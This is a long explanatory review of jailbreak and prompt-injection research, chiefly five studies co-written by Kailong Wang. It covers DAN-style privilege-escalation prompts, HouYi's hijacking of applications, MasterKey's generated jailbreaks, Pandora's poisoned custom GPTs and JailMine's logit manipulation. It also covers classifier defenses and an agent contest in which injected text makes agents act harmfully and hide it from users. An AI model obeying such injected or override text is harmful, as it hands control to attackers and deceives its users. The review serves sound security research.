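# What Kailong Wang's attack research concludes about the robustness of deployed LLM safeguards

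## What did the five studies test, and what do their success rates mean?

Companies that offer large language models prohibit some uses, such as writing malware or harassing people, and enforce these rules with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model or service from producing prohibited output or obeying an attacker. Security researchers attack safeguards to test how well they work. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that they count as successful.

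Kailong Wang is a security researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China, who previously worked at the National University of Singapore. In 2023 and 2024, Wang co-wrote five studies that tested attacks on the safeguards of language models and of products built on them.

The first study, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), classified 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website, which users had written to get ChatGPT to break its rules, and measured how often they worked. A month later, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced HouYi, a tool that inserts an attacker's instructions into the input of a commercial application. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a language model trained to write new jailbreak prompts. *PANDORA* (Deng, Liu and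 colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that plants prohibited material in the documents a customized chatbot consults. *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the current description of the last tool, JailMine, which alters the scores from which a model picks its next words and therefore requires access to the model's internals.

Each study has between six and eleven authors, so the conclusions are the work of teams. Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and Yuekang Li co-wrote all five with Wang, and either Liu or Deng is first author on four. Wang is last author on JailMine and on the published version of the taxonomy. Computer scientists often reserve that position for the senior member of a project.

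Several of the papers changed titles, which makes them hard to trace. A workshop at the software-engineering conference FSE published the taxonomy in 2024 as "A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering", according to the *Kailong Wang 0001* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography. MasterKey first appeared as "Jailbreaker". JailMine was originally titled "Lockpicking LLMs", and the tool is called Vulmine in the current text. The taxonomy preprint's author list also varies, from ten names with Wang eighth in one version to nine names without Wang in the Pandora paper's reference list.

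### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can sit in four places, and a test measures only the safeguards that stand in the attack's way.

In refusal training, the developer changes a model's parameters so that it declines prohibited requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) therefore gets the refusal training too. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and picks among the high scorers. According to Li and colleagues, safety training lowers the scores of words that would begin a compliant answer and favors stock refusals such as "I cannot".

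Safeguards can also sit in two places outside the model. An input check examines the user's text before the model receives it, and output moderation examines the model's text during or after generation. Either can be a keyword filter, which looks for listed words and ignores meaning, or a classifier meant to identify what the text is about. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies on prompt attacks and defenses, sorts defenses in a similar way and adds checks on the model's internal state while it works.

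The fourth place is the surrounding application. An LLM-integrated application inserts user input into instructions written by its developer and sends the combined text to a language model. The developer can word those instructions defensively, process the input in several steps, or discard output in the wrong format. Some of this protection is accidental. In a pilot on ten applications, Liu and colleagues found that format requirements and time limits stopped attacks. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers with the help of passages from a document store, so text can reach the model through the store as well.

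A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its provider prohibits, while prompt injection makes an application's model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The content produced by prompt injection may be harmless. One of the HouYi tests, for example, asks applications for a program that sorts numbers. No provider forbids that, so refusal training gives the model no reason to decline, but a writing assistant that complies lets the attacker use its model for free. The papers mix the two terms. In the taxonomy, Liu and colleagues define jailbreaking as a process that employs prompt injection.

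| Study | First version | Venue | Target | Safeguards in the attack's way | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, Liu and colleagues | May 2023 | FSE workshop, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Refusal training and any filtering by OpenAI | 78 prompts, 40 questions, 31,200 queries |
| HouYi, Liu and colleagues | June 2023 | Preprint | 36 real applications | Developers' instructions and application design | Five scenarios, five tries each |
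| MasterKey, Deng and colleagues | July 2023 | NDSS security symposium, 2024 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Bard, Bing Chat; also Ernie | Refusal training and output moderation | 68,000 pilot queries, 272,000 main queries |
| Pandora, Deng and colleagues | February 2024 | Preprint | Four custom GPTs, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Refusal training and filters, with documents as the way in | About 100 tests per scenario |
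| JailMine, Li and colleagues | May 2024 | Preprint | Five open-weight models | Refusal training; add-on defenses in a separate test | 520 requests |

As of October 2025, dblp listed HouYi, Pandora and JailMine only as preprints.

JailMine is the least relevant of the five studies to deployed safeguards. Li and colleagues tested it on two Llama 2 models, one Llama 3 model, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They ran the models on their own hardware, with access to the internals and without any company's filters. The result is evidence about refusal training and what someone could do with a downloaded model, but not about a chatbot that users can reach only through a website.

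The taxonomy study used the default settings in OpenAI's API and reports a bill of $402.21, which suggests that its queries went through the API and not the ChatGPT website. If so, any moderation that OpenAI applied only on the website would not have affected the results. MasterKey comes closest to a test of complete services, since Deng and colleagues attacked chatbots as the public used them.

### What each study counts as a success

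The headline success rates are 21.58% for MasterKey, 34.8% (GPT-4) and 64.3% (GPT-3.5) for Pandora, 86.1% for HouYi and about 95% for JailMine. On these figures alone, JailMine looks like the strongest attack and MasterKey the weakest.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a ranking. The rates must measure comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. In the paper's medical example, comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another breaches the first condition. The five studies breach the first condition in several ways, starting with how they define success.

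For MasterKey, Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chatbot tried to answer a question that its usage policy forbids. They did not check whether the answer was correct, so a confident but useless reply about malware counts as a success. The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per query or per prompt. In the same experiment, 21.58% of queries succeeded, while 26.05% of the generated prompts succeeded at least once.

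Pandora uses a stricter standard for success than MasterKey. Deng and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and required each response to be relevant to the question and give comprehensive, detailed instructions or explanations. Any response that meets this standard would also meet MasterKey's, so Pandora's success rates would be the same or higher under MasterKey's rule. The sample was small because OpenAI allowed only 40 queries every three hours. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of repetitions, with five rounds in one passage and ten in another.

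HouYi's 86.1% success rate is the share of applications found vulnerable, 31 of 36. Liu and colleagues classed an application as vulnerable if at least one attack succeeded in any of five scenarios. In these, the attacker tries to make the application reveal its hidden instructions, write a sorting program, append a fixed phrase to its answer, draft a spam email, or ask users for their ages. The sorting program and the fixed phrase are harmless in themselves. Producing them shows that the attacker has taken control of the application, which is sensible to measure but differs from obtaining prohibited content.

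The one-success rule made little difference in practice, because attacks succeeded on every try against 27 of the 31 vulnerable applications, in every scenario that applied to them. Counting general chatbots as vulnerable is more doubtful. In their pilot, the researchers discounted successes on two chatbots because a chatbot is meant to answer whatever users ask, yet they included both among the 31. Outsiders also cannot tell a real leak of hidden instructions from text that the model made up, so the researchers had to ask the vendors.

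In the taxonomy, Liu and colleagues decided by hand whether each response breached the prohibited scenario. Two of their eight scenarios, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, had no protection, so every attempt succeeded. Liu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from these two. Their counts by model version add up to 25,241 successes in 31,200 queries, or 80.9%; without the two unprotected scenarios, the rate is 74.5%.

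JailMine uses two models to judge whether an attack succeeded. Llama-Guard-3 checks whether the response breaks safety policy, and a model from the HarmBench benchmark checks whether it addresses the request. An attack counts as successful only if the response meets both criteria. Li and colleagues justify using Llama-Guard-3 by citing its detection rate of nearly 100% for toxic text, but that rate doesn't measure how often it flags harmless text.

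The studies also differ in the number of attempts they allow. JailMine was set to prepare 2,000 candidate manipulations per request, and it stops at the first response that the judges accept. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of repetition alone. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts raise the success rate to about 60%, although the attack itself has not improved. JailMine's attempts are not independent, so the formula cannot be used to correct its 95% success rate. But it does show why JailMine's rate per request, measured after many attempts, should not be ranked against MasterKey's rate per query.

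### Do loose criteria inflate the rates?

By early 2024, other researchers had begun to suspect that much of the jailbreak literature overstated its results. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated scoring methods with the ratings of five paid people on 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts. The crudest method searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did.

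StrongREJECT, the paper's own scoring method, gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the response is. Its average error in the same comparison was 0.01. Souly and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that jailbreaks that make a model willing to answer also tend to make its answers worse. They checked this on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

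Souly and colleagues list two of Wang's studies, the taxonomy and the early version of MasterKey, among eleven papers that claim success rates near 100%. This is wrong for MasterKey, whose average success rate was 21.58%. Their criticism of one of MasterKey's test questions is stronger. The question asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have learned. Any "successful" answer would therefore have to be made up, and MasterKey's rule would still count it as a success.

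People reviewed the responses in four of the five studies (the taxonomy, MasterKey, HouYi and Pandora), so the criticism of refusal-phrase matching does not apply to them directly. Their success rates still depend on what the reviewers were asked to judge. Many responses that count as successes when the reviewer judges whether the model tried to comply would fail if the reviewer judged whether the response would help anyone. Of the four studies, this problem affects MasterKey the most and Pandora the least.

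Work from 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted since the early papers. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when scored by searching for refusal phrases, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected responses merely restated the request. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings to establish which scoring method was right in general, and they do not claim statistical significance. Still, the difference between the two rates is far too large to attribute to the attack.

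Another concern is that JailMine used models as judges, which can be unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of its positive verdicts was wrong. Three general chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which covers only smaller models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

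Some evidence also supports JailMine's results. Souly and colleagues found almost no average bias in the HarmBench classifier, and requiring two models to agree should remove some false positives. But JailMine retries until both models accept a response, and each new response is another chance for them to accept one by mistake. Only human ratings of a sample of JailMine's outputs could show which effect is larger. The test requests are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, 24 of which ask for bomb-making instructions.

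Stricter scoring lowers the average attack's success rate, but the tested models are still unsafe. When Souly and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring of 37 jailbreaks for each question, the average score was 0.95 out of 1 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Llama 3.1 70B. Nguyen and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, 100 times each, using the default settings of a common program for running such models. For half of the requests, at least one response met the StrongREJECT criteria.

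## Did chatbot filters and vendors' fixes stop jailbreaks?

Filters and fixes did not stop jailbreaks in 2023, but they probably made the best-known ones much less effective. Two of the five studies provide the evidence. The taxonomy shows that ChatGPT resisted public jailbreak prompts poorly that spring. MasterKey retried prompts from the same sources later in the year, then tried new ones.

### How well did public prompts work in spring 2023?

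Liu and colleagues had collected their 78 prompts by April 27, 2023. They sorted the prompts by hand into ten patterns and grouped the patterns into three types. Pretending prompts place a prohibited question in a fictional setting, attention-shifting prompts turn the question into a different task, and privilege-escalation prompts tell the model that its restrictions no longer apply. A prompt can belong to more than one type. Pretending appears in 97% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%.

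The 40 test questions cover eight uses that OpenAI prohibited, with five questions for each. The researchers sent every combination of prompt and question to each model five times. The attempts succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 (13,603 of 15,600) and 74.6% of the time on GPT-4 (11,638 of 15,600). The paper's text wrongly gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4.

Both totals include the two categories that had no protection. Without them, the success rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4. When asked questions from the other six categories without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers in only 8 of 150 attempts (5.3%). OpenAI's safeguards therefore worked against direct questions but mostly failed when users added a jailbreak prompt copied from a website.

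GPT-4 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement varied by category. In the category that covers harassment, hate and violence, successful jailbreaks fell by 38%, from 1,432 to 882 out of 1,950. In the other enforced categories, they fell by between 13% and 19%. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resists better because it understands the meaning of its output better. They did not test this, and OpenAI may instead have put more work into the category where successes fell most.

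The paper also ranks the ten patterns by success rate, but most of the rates are based on very few prompts. The numbers of attempts imply that seven patterns occur in three prompts or fewer. The top pattern, with a success rate of 93.5%, occurs in two.

### Did fixes lag behind new prompts?

According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI gradually noticed popular jailbreaks and blocked them, and users responded with improved versions. As evidence, they cite their tests of four versions of a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). The oldest succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, the next two in 196 and 197, and the newest in all 200.

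These figures do not establish the paper's historical account. Three of the four versions, including those with 93 and 197 successes, have the same creation date, February 25, 2023. The study also has no results from when the oldest version was new, so OpenAI may have blocked it later, or it may have failed half the time from the start.

The newest version of the prompt is better evidence that OpenAI was slow to block it. It is dated March 6, and it still worked every time in a study that finished collecting prompts on April 27. If those dates are right and testing followed collection, OpenAI had about seven weeks to block a prompt that anyone could copy.

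MasterKey's pilot experiment suggests the opposite. Deng and colleagues gathered 85 known jailbreak prompts from the same website and the taxonomy, then tried them on four chatbots with questions about adult content, harmful content, privacy violations and illegal activity. The table compares their results with the taxonomy's results for the same four categories and with those for two later sets of prompts.

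| Chatbot | Public prompts in the taxonomy | Public prompts in MasterKey's pilot | GPT-4's rewordings of public prompts | MasterKey's new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 63.6% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | – | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | – | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |

The drop on OpenAI's models between the first two columns is so large that fixes probably explain part of it, but the studies' methods also differed. The taxonomy apparently used OpenAI's API, while MasterKey used the public chatbots, which may have had extra filters. The published examples also suggest that the two studies' questions only partly overlap. Neither study tested a prompt, reported it to the vendor and retested it after a fix, so it is unknown how much the fixes contributed.

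The figures in MasterKey's pilot are also inconsistent. Under the design the paper describes, each chatbot should have received 4,250 queries per category, but the printed counts and percentages imply 1,700. If the counts are complete and the description is right, the rate on GPT-3.5 was 8.4% rather than the printed 21.1%, which would strengthen the case that the old prompts had lost much of their effect.

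The rates below 1% on Bard and Bing Chat are weak evidence of how quickly Google and Microsoft fixed jailbreaks. Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, and the researchers adapted them only by swapping in the other products' names, so the prompts may never have worked on Bard or Bing Chat.

Deng and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Vicuna 13B, on existing jailbreaks to produce new prompts, and rewarded it for prompts that succeeded against several targets. The new prompts did better than the existing ones on every chatbot. Their success rate averaged 21.58% across all four chatbots, and 14.2% when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

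GPT-4 had no special training for rewording jailbreak prompts, yet its rewordings raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 21.1% to 32.7%. This suggests that OpenAI's fixes were partly tied to the wording of particular prompts. On Bard and Bing Chat, the rewordings helped little, and only MasterKey's own prompts succeeded more than occasionally.

Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Ernie, limited the researchers' testing by suspending accounts after repeated failed attempts. Partly for this reason, Deng and colleagues left Ernie out of the pilot and later tried only 20 translated prompts on it, with a success rate of 6.45%. Most success rates in this literature apply to an attacker who can keep trying, which account suspensions prevent unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

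### What did MasterKey infer about the filters?

Bard and Bing Chat did not explain their refusals, so Deng and colleagues looked for clues in how long the chatbots took to respond. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so the time before it stops roughly indicates how much it has written. The researchers checked this on harmless requests and found that the correlation between length and time ranged from 0.47 for Bing Chat to 0.84 for GPT-4, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

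The researchers then compared response times. When a prohibited request followed a harmless one, Bard and Bing Chat took about as long to respond as they did to harmless requests alone. An input filter should have rejected the message at once, so the researchers concluded that neither service checked input.

When the prohibited request came first, Bard stopped after 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 10.5 seconds for harmless requests. Bing Chat stopped after less than 5 seconds, compared with 10 to 20. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that the services checked answers during generation rather than only at the end.

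In the last comparison, the researchers varied where a forbidden word would appear in the answer. The chatbots tended to stop later when the word came later, so the researchers inferred that the filters worked at least partly by matching keywords.

The conclusion about input has some support besides the timing. Both chatbots answered a question on a prohibited subject when the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", although a filter that searched the input for forbidden words should have caught the question.

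The large difference in response times is weaker evidence of checks during generation than it seems. A model trained to refuse may decline a prohibited request immediately, and a short refusal takes little time to generate, so response times alone cannot show whether the model declined or a filter interrupted it.

The keyword inference also has a statistical problem. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance alone were at work, and researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. Deng and colleagues averaged eight p-values, got 0.07, and concluded that the stopping times did not differ significantly from what a keyword filter would produce. But an average of p-values is not itself such a probability, and seven of the eight comparisons were individually significant.

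Those differences were fairly small, though. On Bing Chat they were between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, on responses that took 10 seconds or more. The data still fit a filter that reacts soon after a forbidden word appears, but they cannot show that the filter was matching the word itself, because a fast classifier that analyzes meaning would stop the response at about the same point. The researchers assumed that such a classifier would take noticeably longer. They also say both services do some analysis of meaning, which none of the timing tests isolated.

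Deng and colleagues call their reconstruction an approximation and accept that the real design may differ. The best argument for it is that they used a prompt written with the supposed filter in mind as a seed for MasterKey, whose prompts succeeded on Bard and Bing Chat about 14% of the time. But MasterKey's training also rewarded success directly, so we can't tell from this result how much the keyword theory contributed.

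### How well does output moderation work now?

Some leading companies have since added classifiers that screen text by its meaning. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and uses them to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

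The main test for such a system is whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most prohibited questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a public bug bounty found one. The system also needed 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions.

Further testing exposed a weakness in this first design. Its output classifier checked the answer without the question, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the question and answer together while the model is still writing. In the final version, a monitor that uses little compute screens every conversation by checking the model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

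Anthropic paid testers to attack each version by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This standard is far stricter than MasterKey's, which counted any attempt to answer as a success.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
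|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk jailbreak. The earlier design's rate would have produced about four, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries, so a strict filter no longer has to block many ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

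Even when an attack on these systems succeeds, it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They caution that the size of the loss varies, so attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

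Anthropic's figures describe its own product, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of several companies. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. However, jailbreaking at least some systems took more effort than before. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to jailbreak one model, but more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak another released six months later. Because these were different systems, the comparison shows what strong safeguards can achieve but doesn't measure how fast any one vendor improved.

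The same report casts doubt on the taxonomy's explanation for GPT-4's better results. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between general capability and resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance to how much each company invests in defenses. Companies have concentrated that investment on a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (its team of test attackers), the figure for biological misuse is about five hours for one model. Other prohibited subjects are often much easier to unlock, according to AISI's report.

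Testers soon beat the strongest defenses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers later found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This may have been the same test. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

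To check whether its fixes last, OpenAI now runs the kind of repeated test that was missing in 2023. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI chose the test set, and a high refusal rate on it does not show how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

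Some other vendors' models are much easier to jailbreak. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, developing an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58.

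FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. It also held some attacks back, and it cautions that withstanding the test does not certify a model as secure. Some of the successful jailbreaks combined components from public forums and code repositories. All of them belonged to known classes of attack that other companies already defended against.

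## Do applications built on a model open new ways to attack it?

Applications built on a model do open new ways to attack it, because they combine text from several sources, and anyone who controls part of that text can try to take control of the model. HouYi and Pandora both demonstrated this, although neither tested the kind of attack that most concerns AI companies in 2026.

### Why do models confuse instructions with input?

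An LLM-integrated application sends the developer's instructions and the user's input to the model as one text. It may then display the model's answer or act on it, for example by calling another online service.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the weakness with a recruiting tool. The tool instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

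A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data, even though the developer thinks of the CV as data.

### How many applications did HouYi take over?

Before building HouYi, Liu and colleagues tried existing injection methods on ten commercial applications, using trivial requests such as printing "hello world". They report partial success on two of the ten, although their results table marks three. Of the three, two are chatbots, which answer such requests anyway, and the other generates web pages and returned the phrase inside a page.

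Format rules and time limits hindered the attacks, and so did applications that treated the user's input as material to analyze. One decision-making assistant rephrased whatever the user typed and then listed pros and cons, so it analyzed an inserted command instead of following it.

HouYi uses a language model to work out what an application does, write an attack to suit it, and revise the attack if it fails. The researchers ran it on the same ten applications and 26 others. It worked on 31 of the 36, including eight of the original ten, and every earlier attack had failed on five of those eight. This is the study's clearest evidence that accidental obstacles offer little protection against an attacker who adapts.

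Ten vendors confirmed the flaw, including Notion, whose productivity software had more than 20 million users. For the other 21 applications, the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of the output.

Liu and colleagues also examined why five applications resisted. Three used models specialized for a single kind of task, such as customer service. A fourth parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it. The last combined a language model with a text-to-speech model, and the researchers thought a more carefully designed attack might still work on it. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing one feature of an application at a time.

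A later experiment supports the explanation about specialized models. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) used a modified HouYi to test JATMO, a defense that takes a model not trained to follow instructions and trains it for one task, in this case summarizing product reviews. The attacks tried to make each model add a fixed word to its summary or reveal the date, with 72 prompts for each goal.

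| Model | Attack success rate | Summary quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B with JATMO | 9.68% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B with JATMO | 11.11% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B with JATMO | 25.00% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same task | 100% | 0.88 |

The experiment does not test the Qwen and Llama models without the defense, so some of the difference from GPT-3.5 Turbo may come from the models themselves. Suri and McCrae conclude that better summarizers are easier to hijack. But their quality score measures overlap with summaries written by GPT-3.5, which favors GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three other models are too few to establish a trend. The defense also restricts a model to one task, so the model cannot serve as a general assistant.

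### What could an attacker gain?

The two main harms the study demonstrated are leaked instructions and free use of computing that the developer pays for. The test for leaks applied to 13 of the 31 vulnerable applications, and it succeeded on each of the 13 in at least three of five tries. Some of the other 18 have no hidden instructions to leak.

One of the 13 was Writesonic, a writing assistant with more than 200,000 active users. Its developers confirmed the leak. The researchers used the leaked text to build a copy and found that its answers closely resembled the original's. But the one test question they quote is about the location of the US capital. Two products built on similar models would give similar answers to that question whatever their instructions, so this example is weak evidence that the copy could replace Writesonic.

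Liu and colleagues estimated the financial harm using Parea, a free application that improves users' prompts. They assumed that an attacker could make it process 90,000 tokens a minute, or 129.6 million a day. At the 2023 price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, this would cost the developer $259.20 a day.

This is a hypothetical cost to Parea, based on constant abuse at the assumed rate. The researchers also warn that the industry could lose millions of dollars. Applying the Parea estimate to all 31 applications for a year gives about $2.9 million, assuming nobody notices and blocks the traffic.

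Liu and colleagues then tested six defenses that developers had proposed. Five change the combined text, for example by adding a warning or marking where the user's input begins and ends. The sixth uses a separate model to detect attacks. HouYi got past all six, but the paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a defense stopped most attacks or none.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

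Liu and colleagues modeled HouYi partly on SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, an attacker can enter text that completes the intended command and adds another.

The comparison with SQL injection helped the researchers design an attack, but their results suggest that the similarity is limited. Of the three reduced versions of HouYi they tested, the one that relied on syntax alone, which is closest to SQL injection, did worst, and the one that relied on meaning did best.

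David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can label the data, try to detect attacks or train a model to prioritize instructions, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not enforce. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

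David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. If nobody can make the model immune to this, the ordinary software around it has to limit what it can do. David C endorses the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. While an assistant reads a stranger's email, for example, it should not have access to tools the stranger may not use. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

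This argument is about guarantees and does not predict how often attacks will succeed. A model could resist almost every attack and still lack the firm boundary that parameterized queries provide.

### What did Pandora add?

In Pandora, the attacker builds the application rather than typing into someone else's, as in HouYi. Deng and colleagues created four custom GPTs, one each for adult content, harmful content, privacy violations and illegal activity. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and documents. The team supplied documents containing prohibited material and told each GPT to base its answers on them.

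| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions to ChatGPT | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Custom GPTs with prohibited documents | 64.3% | 34.8% |

Pandora's success rate on GPT-4 ranged from 19% for adult content to 56% for privacy violations. Deng and colleagues say it outperformed direct jailbreak attacks, but they compared its custom GPTs only with plain questions, which ChatGPT nearly always refused. MasterKey's jailbreak prompts succeeded 14.5% of the time on GPT-4 under a looser standard. Pandora may well be the stronger attack, but the two studies used different questions at different times.

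The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the roughly 100 tests for each subject and model repeat the same ten prompts. The researchers added both documents and special instructions but did not test a custom GPT with the instructions alone, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed.

The attack's potential harm is also uncertain, because the attacker already has the prohibited material. A custom GPT could make that material easier for other people to find and use, and the model may add knowledge of its own. But the reviewers judged whether answers were relevant and detailed, not how much the answers added to the documents. Pandora therefore shows that OpenAI's safeguards often failed to stop a custom GPT from passing on prohibited material, but gives little evidence of whether the attack extracts dangerous knowledge from the model. Deng and colleagues left defenses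 to future work.

### Which attack matters most for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task. The main concern about agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text.

| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker controls | Main victim |
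|---|---|---|---|
| HouYi | The application's user | The user's input | The developer |
| Pandora | The application's builder | Instructions and documents | People harmed by the prohibited content |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Part of a web page, email or file | The agent's user |

In 2023, Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded indirect attacks from their tests. Pandora uses planted documents, but its attacker also controls the instructions, which an outsider normally cannot do. Neither study's success rate therefore shows how often an ordinary user's agent would follow instructions on a hostile web page.

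Browsers make the problem especially hard. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry malicious instructions, and that the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had just updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated testing found a new class of attacks, according to its post.

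### How often do agents obey hostile text now?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, from a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

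Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so persistent attackers continued to find new ones.

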